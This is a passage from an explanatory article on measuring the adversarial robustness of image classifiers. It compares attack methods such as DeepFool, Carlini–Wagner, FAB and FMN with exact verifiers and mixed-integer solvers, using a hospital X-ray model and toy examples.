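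For robust accuracy, *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) similarly found that training networks against larger perturbations narrowed the gap between their accuracy under projected gradient descent and the accuracy a verifier could prove.

Calibration requires the exact distances of at least some inputs, and exact methods are feasible mainly for small networks. For a large X-ray model, the hospital may be unable to measure how much its attack overestimates the distance.

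Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. If a developer masks a model's gradients, an attack may find a perturbation of 10 levels for an X-ray that is only 2 levels from the boundary. Dividing by 1.05 gives 9.5, so the fragile prediction passes a test at 8 levels. Someone who knows which attack the hospital uses could also search for altered X-rays whose distance from the boundary the attack greatly overestimates.

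Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient-based attacks do not accurately evaluate models whose gradients are hidden. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models. The argument is therefore strongest for a hospital that calibrates the attack on its own model and receives untampered X-rays.

### Finding a distance with yes-or-no tests

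According to *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most verifiers only determine whether adversarial examples exist within a given budget, while a security analyst wants to know the smallest perturbation that produces one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that repeating the yes-or-no test in a binary search (bisection) gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

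A binary search for the boundary distance starts with a range that contains it, such as 0 to 32 levels. Each test checks whether an adversarial example exists within a budget set at the middle of the range. If one does, the distance is in the lower half, and otherwise it is in the upper half. Five tests narrow the range from 32 levels to 1, and n tests narrow it by a factor of 2ⁿ.

The following table applies this method to an X-ray with a true distance of 11.3 levels. The last three columns show what happens if a heuristic attack misses the adversarial example in the first test.

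| Budget, exact test | Adversarial example? | Remaining range | Budget, heuristic attack | Attack's result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 0–16 | 16 | missed | 16–32 |
| 8 | no | 8–16 | 24 | found | 16–24 |
| 12 | yes | 8–12 | 20 | found | 16–20 |
| 10 | no | 10–12 | 18 | found | 16–18 |
| 11 | no | 11–12 | 17 | found | 16–17 |

One miss makes the estimate more than 40% too high. The search never returns to budgets below 16, and the four successes that follow don't show that anything went wrong. Recording the size of each perturbation would reveal the mistake only if one happened to be smaller than 16.

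An attack is also more likely to miss when the budget is only slightly larger than the true distance, because few adversarial examples lie within it. As bisection narrows the range, more of its tests use such budgets.

For attacks that need a fixed budget, Marro and Lombardi tried up to 30 budgets, each 25% smaller than the last, and then ran a 20-step binary search. They also modified the attacks to return the closest adversarial example found. This search makes the final range very narrow, but the true distance may still lie outside it.

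Incomplete verifiers, which sometimes give no answer, cause the opposite error. A search that treats every missing proof as a failure of the model underestimates the distance. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) therefore distinguishes the nearly exact radius that bisection finds with a complete verifier from the underestimate it finds with an incomplete one.

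*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used projected gradient descent to find an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary and an incomplete verifier to find a lower bound. The most precise version of the verifier was so slow that the experiment covered only ten samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Exact tests also tend to take longer as the budget grows. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* attributes this to the larger number of perturbations the verifier has to rule out. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, shows how steep the increase can be. It skips images for which an attack has already found an adversarial example within the budget. On a network of 512 neurons, these were its results for the remaining images:

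| Pixels that may change | Images left to verify | Proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 10.1 s |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 17.8 s |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 53.7 s |

A search that starts with a large perturbation budget may run out of time on its first test. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn use verifiers to study how robustness varies across inputs, instead of reporting only robust accuracy at one budget. They found that complete verification of some networks trained on CIFAR photographs or traffic signs took so much computation that it limited the precision of these distributions.

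### The difficulty of attacking, certifying and training

Besides the two complexity results described earlier, on attacking and certifying a ReLU network, Marro and Lombardi prove a third on training one. All three describe the worst case:

| Question | Complexity | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does an adversarial example exist within the budget? | NP-complete | one altered input that changes the label |
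| Is the model locally robust at this input? | coNP-complete | the same label for every altered input |
| Do any allowed weights make the model locally robust at this input? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | one set of weights that keeps the label the same for every altered input |

A question is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes", and in coNP if it can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, and whether a model is locally robust is in coNP, because an adversarial example proves "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class.

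Katz and colleagues had shown in 2017 that proving certain properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi extend this to adversarial attacks by turning a logic problem called 3SAT into a network:

1. A 3SAT formula contains clauses such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.
2. The network has one input value for each variable. A value above 1/2 means "true", and any other value means "false".
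3. The attack starts with every value at 1/2 and has an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2, so it can reach every combination of true and false.
4. Additions, multiplications by constants and ReLUs can reproduce "and", "or" and "not". The network uses them to predict class 1 where the formula is true and class 0 where it is false. It also predicts class 0 at the starting input.

An adversarial example exists exactly when the 3SAT formula has a solution. A program that could quickly decide whether any given ReLU network has an adversarial example could therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly, which no known program can do.

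This also limits how general a predictable overestimate can be. If a fast attack overestimated the distance by exactly 10% on every ReLU network, dividing its result by 1.1 would solve 3SAT. A fast attack whose result was always within a factor of 100 of the true distance would also be enough, because an adversarial example lies within 1/2 of the starting input when the formula has a solution, and none exists at any distance when it doesn't. Unless all NP problems can be solved quickly, an overestimate can be predictable only on particular networks, and researchers have to establish this by measurement.

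Finding robust weights is probably even harder. Checking one candidate set of weights requires answering the coNP-complete question, and there may be a huge number of candidates. Complexity theorists generally expect Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems to remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly. Marro and Lombardi's result applies even if the model has to be robust at only one input.

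The result depends on restricting the weights. If any weights were allowed, a developer could pick ones that produce a constant classifier, which is locally robust everywhere but useless. In the proof, the weights the developer may choose can only be 0 or 1, which represent false and true in another logic problem.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. They also list advantages for the attacker that do not depend on it. An attacker can study the model and concentrate on one input, while a defence must protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Because these advantages could also explain the broken defences, the breaks are weak evidence that computational complexity is the cause.

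### Trained networks and the worst case

The networks in these proofs encode logic problems, and training on X-rays may never produce anything like them. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose the networks without considering how likely they are to arise naturally. Assuming the usual conjectures, their results rule out a fast exact method that works for every ReLU network. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to attack or certify, or how much a heuristic attack overestimates the distance on it.

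Robustness is provably easier to measure for some classifiers. A linear model has an exact formula for the distance to its decision boundary. Marro and Lombardi also cite a fast method by Awasthi and colleagues that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example for certain classifiers based on quadratic formulas.

Trained networks can also have features that make exact methods faster. A solver may have to consider negative and positive inputs separately for every ReLU. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* found that many ReLUs stay in the same case for every image within the budget, so the solver can treat them as linear and check far fewer combinations. This helped the solver calculate the exact robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers for the first time. Marro and Lombardi later used the same solver to find exact distances for most of the images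 they tested on small networks.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verifiers either use approximate bounds or need more computation to give complete answers. For a physician using a large X-ray model, a verifier may therefore give only a lower bound on the boundary distance of her patient's scan, and an attack gives an upper bound.

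## How attacks search for the nearest boundary point

How far an attack overestimates the boundary distance depends on how it searches. A classifier with two input values is small enough to follow each method by hand. Suppose its score is

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4

and it predicts one class where the score is negative and the other where it is positive. The decision boundary is then a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The input (1, 0) lies inside the circle, an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the nearest boundary point, (2, 0).

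### Projected gradient descent

Unlike the ℓ∞ version described earlier, the ℓ2 version of projected gradient descent moves a set distance along the gradient itself at each step. If the perturbation is then longer than the budget ε, the attack projects it back by shortening it to length ε. The attack can stop as soon as the prediction changes.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, compared six step sizes and chose a quarter of the budget for ℓ2. With that step size and a budget of 1.8, the attack moves from (1, 0) to (1.45, 0), (1.9, 0) and (2.35, 0). It stops at the third point, which is outside the circle, with a perturbation of 1.35. Without the stopping rule, it would continue to (2.8, 0), at the edge of the budget, and the perturbation would be 1.8. With a budget of 0.9, it would find no point outside the circle.

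The true distance is 1 in every case. The result is usually too large because the attack maximises the loss, as *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains, and the loss has no penalty for the size of the perturbation. Any point within the budget is therefore as acceptable as any other.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, published in 2015, needs no budget. It treats the model as linear around the current point, moves to where the decision boundary would then be, and repeats:

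1. Estimate the distance to every other class's boundary with the earlier formula for linear models, using the gradients of the scores at the current point in place of the weights.
2. Choose the class with the smallest estimate, and move to the nearest point of its estimated boundary.
3. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 from the new point.

For ℓ∞, the move changes every pixel by the estimated distance, up or down.

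At (1, 0), the score is −3 and its gradient is (2, 0). The estimated distance is 3/2, so the first step lands at (2.5, 0), where the score is 2.25. The prediction has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns 1.5. This estimate is 50% too high because the score rises faster as the point moves outwards.

Bisection along the segment between the two points corrects this error. The midpoint, (1.75, 0), is inside the circle, and the next test point, (2.125, 0), is outside. After ten tests, the remaining interval is about 0.0015 long and contains the boundary point (2, 0), so the estimated distance is almost exactly 1.

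When the boundary curves the other way, DeepFool can approach it without crossing it. Starting from (4, 0), outside the circle, it moves along the horizontal axis to 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which moves the last point to 1.96, just inside the circle. In the earlier example, the same factor would raise the reported distance from 1.5 to 1.53.

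Bisection cannot correct a wrong direction. Suppose the score is x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, so that the boundary is an ellipse, and the input is (1, 0.25). The gradient there points 45° above the x₁-axis, but the shortest route to the boundary is at about 69°. DeepFool's first step ends 0.972 away from the input. Bisection reduces this to 0.626, the distance to the boundary along the 45° line, which is still more than the true distance of 0.585.

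If DeepFool needs several steps, it starts each one from the latest point and does not steer back towards the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and might not find the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results were good approximations.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack, published in 2016, combines the size of the perturbation and the misclassification in a single quantity to minimise:

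‖x′ − x‖₂² + C · max(original class's score − highest other score, 0)

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation. The second is positive while the model keeps its original prediction and zero once the prediction changes. The weight C sets the balance between them.

In the circle example, let the gap between the two scores be 4 − x₁² − x₂² inside the circle. With C = 0.25, the minimum is at (1.33, 0), where the prediction has not changed. A longer perturbation would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the weighted misclassification term. With C = 0.5, the minimum is at (2, 0), the nearest boundary point. A perfect optimiser would find the same point for any larger C. But in practice, a large C makes the misclassification term dominate, and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and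 Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

The attack therefore must also search for a suitable C, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. Rony and colleagues found that the best value for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. The attack has to repeat this search for every image, often with thousands of iterations.

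To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and changes v instead of the pixel. A confidence setting, κ, can require the new class to lead by a certain margin. When measuring distance, κ should be zero, because a positive value pushes the result beyond the boundary.

Szegedy and colleagues had already used a weighted sum in 2013. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the Carlini–Wagner objective differs from theirs only in replacing the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) with the gap between scores. The approach is still in use. The Tübingen distances come from a search by Paiton and colleagues that minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the reciprocal of the cross-entropy loss, and uses binary search to choose the weight.

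### FAB

Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, to correct DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the input. It also treats the model as linear at the current point and chooses the nearest estimated boundary, but then it does the following:

1. Find the point A on the estimated boundary nearest to the current point, and the point B on it nearest to the original input.
2. Move to (1 − α)A + αB, which pulls the search towards the original input.
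3. Overshoot slightly, usually by 5%, to help cross the true boundary.
4. If the prediction has changed, record the perturbation, move 10% of the way back to the original input, and continue from there.

The pull α is the current point's distance to the estimated boundary, divided by the sum of that distance and the original input's distance to the same boundary. Croce and Hein cap α at 0.1 or less. They keep it small near the boundary because the linear estimate is most accurate near the current point and may be poor near the original input.

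On the ellipse, FAB's first point is the same as DeepFool's, but FAB then continues. With a cap of 0.1 and no overshoot, these are the distances:

| Method | Distance from (1, 0.25) |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.972 |
| DeepFool with bisection | 0.626 |
| FAB, second iteration | 0.665 |
| FAB, fourth iteration | 0.624 |
| FAB, sixth iteration | 0.609 |
| True distance | 0.585 |

After its last iteration, FAB takes three more steps along the segment between its best point and the original input. Each step is like bisection, but uses the scores at the two ends to estimate where the boundary lies instead of taking the midpoint.

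FAB also handles the limits on pixel values more accurately than DeepFool. In the earlier linear example, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation led to the invalid point (4, −0.5). DeepFool resets the negative value to zero, giving (4, 0), which does not reach the boundary. FAB includes the limits when it computes the nearest point, so it finds the valid boundary point (3.33, 0).

### DDN and FMN

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, avoids the weight C by setting the perturbation's length directly. In each iteration, it shrinks the length ε to (1 − γ)ε if the current point is misclassified and enlarges it to (1 + γ)ε otherwise. It then takes a gradient step and rescales the whole perturbation to the new length, so the gradient determines only the direction.

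Suppose ε starts at 1 and γ is 0.1. From (1, 0), the first perturbation has length 1.1 and crosses the circle. The second has length 0.99 and doesn't reach it, and the third crosses it again with length 1.089. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the length by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the smallest successful perturbation shrinks by 1% every two steps. After 19 steps, its length is 1.005.

DDN does not search over weights, so it is much faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took Rony and colleagues under ten minutes with DDN and over 35 hours with Carlini–Wagner.

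DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. It starts from the input itself and updates the radius ε as follows:

- Before the first success, ε is the current perturbation's size plus a DeepFool-style estimate of the remaining distance. In the circle example, the first radius is 0 + 3/2 = 1.5.
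- After a success, ε becomes (1 − γ)ε, or the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far if that is smaller.
- After a failure that follows an earlier success, ε becomes (1 + γ)ε.

FMN then takes a gradient step and trims the perturbation only if it exceeds ε. DDN instead always rescales it to exactly ε, which Pintor and colleagues think hinders the search for a good direction in norms such as ℓ0 and ℓ1.

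The constant γ in DDN also limits how closely the search can settle on the boundary. FMN reduces γ over K iterations:

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(kπ/K))

If γ starts at 10% and ends at 0.1%, it is about 5% halfway through. The radius therefore changes quickly at first and very little at the end. The gradient steps shrink in the same way. As the point crosses back and forth over the boundary, it also moves along the boundary until it reaches a place where no small move shortens the perturbation.

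*HO-FMN* (2024) later split FMN into interchangeable parts, so that users can choose the loss function, the optimiser and the step-size schedule separately.

### APGDmin

The newest of these attacks adapts a strong fixed-budget method. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent. Scionis and colleagues report that it is one of the best attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ even though its designers built it for a fixed budget. Their 2026 version, APGDmin, keeps its gradient steps but gives each input a radius that changes during the run:

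1. A linear estimate of the distance to the boundary sets the first radius.
2. The attack takes an APGD step and projects the result onto the current radius.
3. After a success, it saves the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrinks the radius towards that size. After a failure, it enlarges the radius.
4. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 8 levels to 6, a step of 2 levels becomes 1.5.
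5. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

The radius changes more slowly over time, as in FMN. An evaluator can estimate a distance in one run instead of doing a separate run at each budget.

### Which attacks are still in use

All of these attacks except APGDmin date from 2021 or earlier, but evaluators still use most of them, directly or as parts of newer attacks.

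| Attack | First published | Norms | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2015 | ℓp in general | its linear estimate sets the first radius in FMN and APGDmin |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2016 | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | a slower, stronger test than the fast gradient sign method |
| Projected gradient descent | 2017 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | mainly as APGD, for evaluation and adversarial training |
| DDN | 2018 | ℓ2 | in the attack pool of Scionis and colleagues |
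| FAB | 2019 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | one of AutoAttack's four attacks |
| FMN | 2021 | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | in the same pool as DDN |
| APGDmin | 2026 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | in the same pool as DDN |

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as a stronger benchmark that requires more computation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses APGD to produce the altered images for adversarial training.

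Scionis and colleagues' pool also contains ALMA and two "primal–dual" attacks, PDGD and PDPGD. Like Carlini–Wagner, they balance the size of the perturbation against misclassification, but they adjust the weight between the two during the run instead of restarting for each new weight.

### Restarts, targeted runs and attack pools

A single run follows one path and may reach a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. Suppose an input has only one value, and the boundary lies 1 unit to its left and 3 units to its right. The score of the predicted class falls steadily to the right, but to the left it rises a little before dropping steeply. The attack therefore follows the gradient at the input to the right and reports a distance of 3. Bisection cannot correct this, because it only searches between the input and the point on the right.

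Restarts begin the search from other points. FAB chooses random points at half the distance of its best perturbation so far, so they are 1.5 from the input in this example. A restart on the left would begin beyond the boundary there, and FAB would then find the distance of 1. An image with thousands of pixels has far more directions than restarts can cover, so they may still miss the nearest part of the boundary.

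A targeted attack searches towards a chosen class. In the earlier photograph of a dog, "cat" had the second-highest score, but the horse boundary was nearer. An attack that reduces the gap between the two highest scores would first move towards "cat", while one targeting "horse" would move towards the nearest boundary. The target only guides the search, and any misclassification found on the way counts. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result.

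Targeting can also save computation. Ordinary FAB needs a gradient for every class in each iteration, which means 1,000 gradients for ImageNet, while the targeted version needs only the gradient of the difference between the original class's score and the target's. Croce and Hein target only the classes with the highest scores.

An attack pool combines several attacks, restarts and targeted runs, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each input. Suppose three attacks return these distances, in brightness levels:

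| | X-ray 1 | X-ray 2 | X-ray 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Attack A | 2.1 | 7 | 9.9 |
| Attack B | 3 | 5.2 | 11 |
| Attack C | 2.6 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Pool | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

Each attack overestimates at least one distance by 30% or more, but the pool's estimate is never more than 5% too high. Every successful perturbation gives an upper bound on the true distance, so adding an attack either lowers the pool's estimate towards that distance or leaves it unchanged. This holds only if the evaluator confirms each success by running the model on the altered image, after any rounding to whole brightness levels.

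A larger pool takes more computation, so Scionis and colleagues select its members with a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty pool and repeatedly adds whatever improves the results most per extra query on 17 training models. They measure computation in queries, where one query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Each attack may use up to 1,000 queries per run. They also allow five random restarts for most attacks, and runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

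For ℓ∞, the algorithm's 4,000-query pool allocates 800 queries to FMN and 3,200 to APGDmin. Of those 3,200, 2,400 go to a version of APGDmin whose loss is a ratio of logit differences, including 1,700 for its restarts. The ℓ2 pools contain ALMA, PDGD and APGDmin. DDN was also available for ℓ2, but the algorithm allocated it no queries.

A pool of attacks helps most when the attacks fail on different inputs. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations of the same technique and tend to fail together. If three attacks follow the same misleading gradient, they may all return a distance of 10 levels for an X-ray whose true distance is 2.

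### Why a search fails

All the attacks described so far need useful gradients, which a model can lack for several reasons. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three cases: vanishing gradients approach zero, shattered gradients come from operations without a usable slope, and stochastic gradients are disturbed by random operations.

Large scores alone can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. Multiplying the X-ray model's scores of 2.1 and 0.4 by 100 doesn't move the boundary, but it lowers the probability of "normal" to about 10⁻⁷⁴, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

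Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. At 8/255, the model's accuracy under projected gradient descent was 90.2%. Dividing the model's scores by a million reduced its accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size then reduced it to 2.5%. Under FAB, accuracy was 0.3% without any rescaling, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change FAB's linear distance estimate.

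A gradient can also be large but misleading. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, followed the gradient away from CIFAR-10 images and recorded the loss. In ordinary networks, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. In networks that masked their gradients, it rose sharply close to the image but soon fell, so one large step in this direction usually failed. The table compares the accuracy of four networks under different attacks at 8/255, including SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs alone.

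| Training method | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial, fast gradient sign at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with clipped weight updates | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

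The fast gradient sign method raises the second network's accuracy from 71.0% to 77.0%, but projected gradient descent reduces it to zero. For Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, three quite different attacks all give an accuracy of about 75%, but AutoAttack lowers it to 39.0%. Similar results from different attacks are therefore weak evidence that their estimates are accurate.

Gomes lists several warning signs of masked gradients. An attack without access to gradients may do better than one with access, or accuracy may stay the same as the budget grows. An attack with an unlimited budget may also fail on some images, even though it could turn any image into any other and should always succeed. Against Adversarial Interpolation, projected gradient descent with an unlimited budget still left an accuracy of 4.0%.

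Some models contain steps that have no useful gradient. Suppose the X-ray software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness values before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can run the real model forwards but compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and Rony and colleagues say it broke several defences. If a model has random steps, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs. For both techniques, the attacker must know how the model works and adapt the attack to it.

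Even with accurate gradients, a search can end in a local minimum, as in the example with boundaries on both sides of the input. The perturbation it finds may be the smallest in its neighbourhood and meet the boundary at a right angle, so smaller steps or more iterations will not improve it.

### Attacks that see only the label

Some attacks need only the predicted label, not gradients or scores. They start from an image that the model places in another class, such as another patient's X-ray, and move along the boundary towards the original image.

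In the circle example, such an attack might begin on the boundary at (0, 2), 2.24 from the input (1, 0). Moving 30° around the circle towards the input reduces the distance to 1.73, another 30° to 1.24, and the last 30° brings the attack to (2, 0), at a distance of 1.

The Boundary Attack proposes a small random step along the boundary and a small step towards the original image. It keeps the result if the model still assigns it a different class from the original, and otherwise tries again. Wiyatno and colleagues note that it may need hundreds of thousands of updates.

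HopSkipJump needs fewer random moves because it estimates the gradient's direction, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes. At a boundary point, it tests many small random changes and records which ones give a different prediction from the original image's. Their average direction points roughly across the boundary. The attack takes a step that way, then uses a binary search towards the original image to return to the boundary.

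Attacks that do not use gradients can still work when a model masks its gradients or includes a rounding step. Because these attacks start from a misclassified image, they always return an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, whereas a gradient attack may return nothing. But the bound may be loose if the attack runs out of queries or ends at a part of the boundary that is not the nearest, and a model with random steps may give the same image different labels. Any attack that returns a distance for each input can be added to a pool, so Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks to theirs.

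## How close attack estimates come to the true distance

Evaluators can find out how much an attack overestimates an X-ray's distance from the decision boundary only by computing the true distance or proving a lower bound on it. Neither is feasible for most large networks, so they can only compare attacks with each other.

A toy network with one input value and two ReLUs is enough to show how such proofs work:

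h₁ = max(x, 0)

h₂ = max(−x − 0.2, 0)

gap between the two scores = 4 − 5h₁ − 5h₂

At the input x = 0, both ReLUs return zero and the gap is 4. Raising x to 0.8 or lowering it to −1 closes the gap, so the true boundary distance is 0.8.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. As described earlier, such a limit on the gap between the top two scores guarantees a minimum boundary distance. If the constant is L, the distance is at least

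gap / L

With several classes, L must limit how fast the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score can change. If the gap is 4 and L is 10, the distance is at least 0.4. If the limit of 10 applies to each score separately, one score can fall while the other rises, so the gap can shrink by 20 per unit of distance and the guaranteed distance is only 0.2.

A simple way to find a constant is to combine the constants of the layers. In the toy network, moving x by 1 changes each ReLU's output by at most 1, and each output counts five times in the gap, so this method gives 5 + 5 = 10. But h₁ changes only when x is positive and h₂ only when x is below −0.2. They never change together, so the smallest valid constant is 5, which would prove the full distance of 0.8. In a deep network, the method can lose precision this way at every layer.

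Developers can also design a network to have a small constant. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares one such network, SortNet, with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. It reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. At a budget of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.39% and the best ReLU network's is 35.84%. At 2/255, SortNet's is lower, at 56.94% against 65.08%. Ordinary adversarial training encourages a small constant only indirectly, according to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024).

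### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel within the budget and computes the lowest and highest output of each layer in turn. For the toy network with a budget of 0.6, the calculation looks like this:

| | x from −0.6 to 0.6 | x from −0.6 to 0 | x from 0 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 |
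| Gap is at least | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Over the whole range, the lower bound on the gap is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. The method assumes that h₁ and h₂ can both reach their maximum at the same x, which is impossible. Splitting the range at zero rules out this combination. The lower bound is then positive on both halves, which proves local robustness at 0.6. The split extends the proofs from budgets below 0.5 to any budget below 0.8, the true distance.

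In real networks, the intervals can become too wide to be useful. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) compared interval limits with the smallest gap they found by sampling inputs within the budget. In 16 of 90 test problems with MNIST networks, the limit was too low by at least 200,000 times that gap. Modern verifiers therefore combine splitting with tighter limits, computed by tracking how each ReLU's output depends on the input.

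### Exact distances from a mixed-integer solver

A mixed-integer solver minimises a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but one extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1, makes it fit. Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, and its output is h. The constraints are:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × a
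- h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The solver can therefore set the ReLU to active or inactive, but h must always equal what the real ReLU would output. A ReLU that stays active or inactive throughout the range needs no extra variable.

To find the ℓ∞ distance, the solver minimises a number t. It requires that no pixel change by more than t and that some other class score at least as high as the predicted one. Troxell and colleagues solve this problem once for each other class and take the smallest t. In the toy network, there are four combinations to consider:

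| h₁ | h₂ | Smallest change that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0.8 |
| inactive | active | 1.0 |
| inactive | inactive | none, because the gap stays at 4 |
| active | active | none, because no x allows it |

The answer is 0.8. A network with 100 undecided ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so the solver cannot try them all. It first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it quick to compute a lower limit on t for whole groups of combinations. It then discards every group whose limit is above the best solution so far. When the lower limit meets the best solution, the distance is exact. If time runs out first, the solver returns the range between the two.

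### The networks that verifiers can handle

Troxell and colleagues write that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but how a network was trained can matter as much as its size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on pairs of seven-layer networks with identical architectures. One network in each pair had ordinary adversarial training, while the other learned from the first and also trained on interval bounds, which makes proofs easier. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier proved 65.08% of the test images robust for the second network. For the first, it tried ten images and proved none robust within the 1,000-second limit.

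Even on established benchmarks, verifiers often run out of time. Troxell and colleagues gave five leading verifiers six minutes per problem. The most any verifier solved was 47 of 90 problems with fully connected MNIST networks and 20 of 30 with convolutional networks. The verifiers only had to decide whether the model was locally robust at one perturbation budget, which is easier than finding the exact distance.

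They also built problems whose answers they knew in advance. For some of these, they computed the exact distance and set the perturbation budget just below it. At 99.9% of the exact distance, several verifiers wrongly reported an adversarial example, mainly because of rounding. With budgets above the exact distance, the researchers found a bug that made a popular verifier declare fragile inputs robust, which its developers have since fixed. Certified and exact distances can therefore be wrong because of errors in the software, even when the mathematics is correct.

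### UG100

UG100, a data set by Marro and Lombardi, provides the largest comparison between attacks and exact distances in this literature. They knew of only one similar comparison, by Carlini, Katz and colleagues in 2017, which tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on 90 MNIST images and a network of about 20,000 parameters.

UG100 covers 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each data set, Marro and Lombardi designed three small architectures and trained each one in three ways: standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus a term that discourages ReLUs from switching between active and inactive. This gave nine networks per data set, each with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

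They ran their pool of seven ℓ∞ attacks on every image, then computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver. To save time, they limited the solver's search to the distance at which the attacks had found an adversarial example, plus some allowance for rounding. This should not bias the exact result, because the nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than one already found. The solver had up to two minutes for a first attempt and up to two hours for a second.

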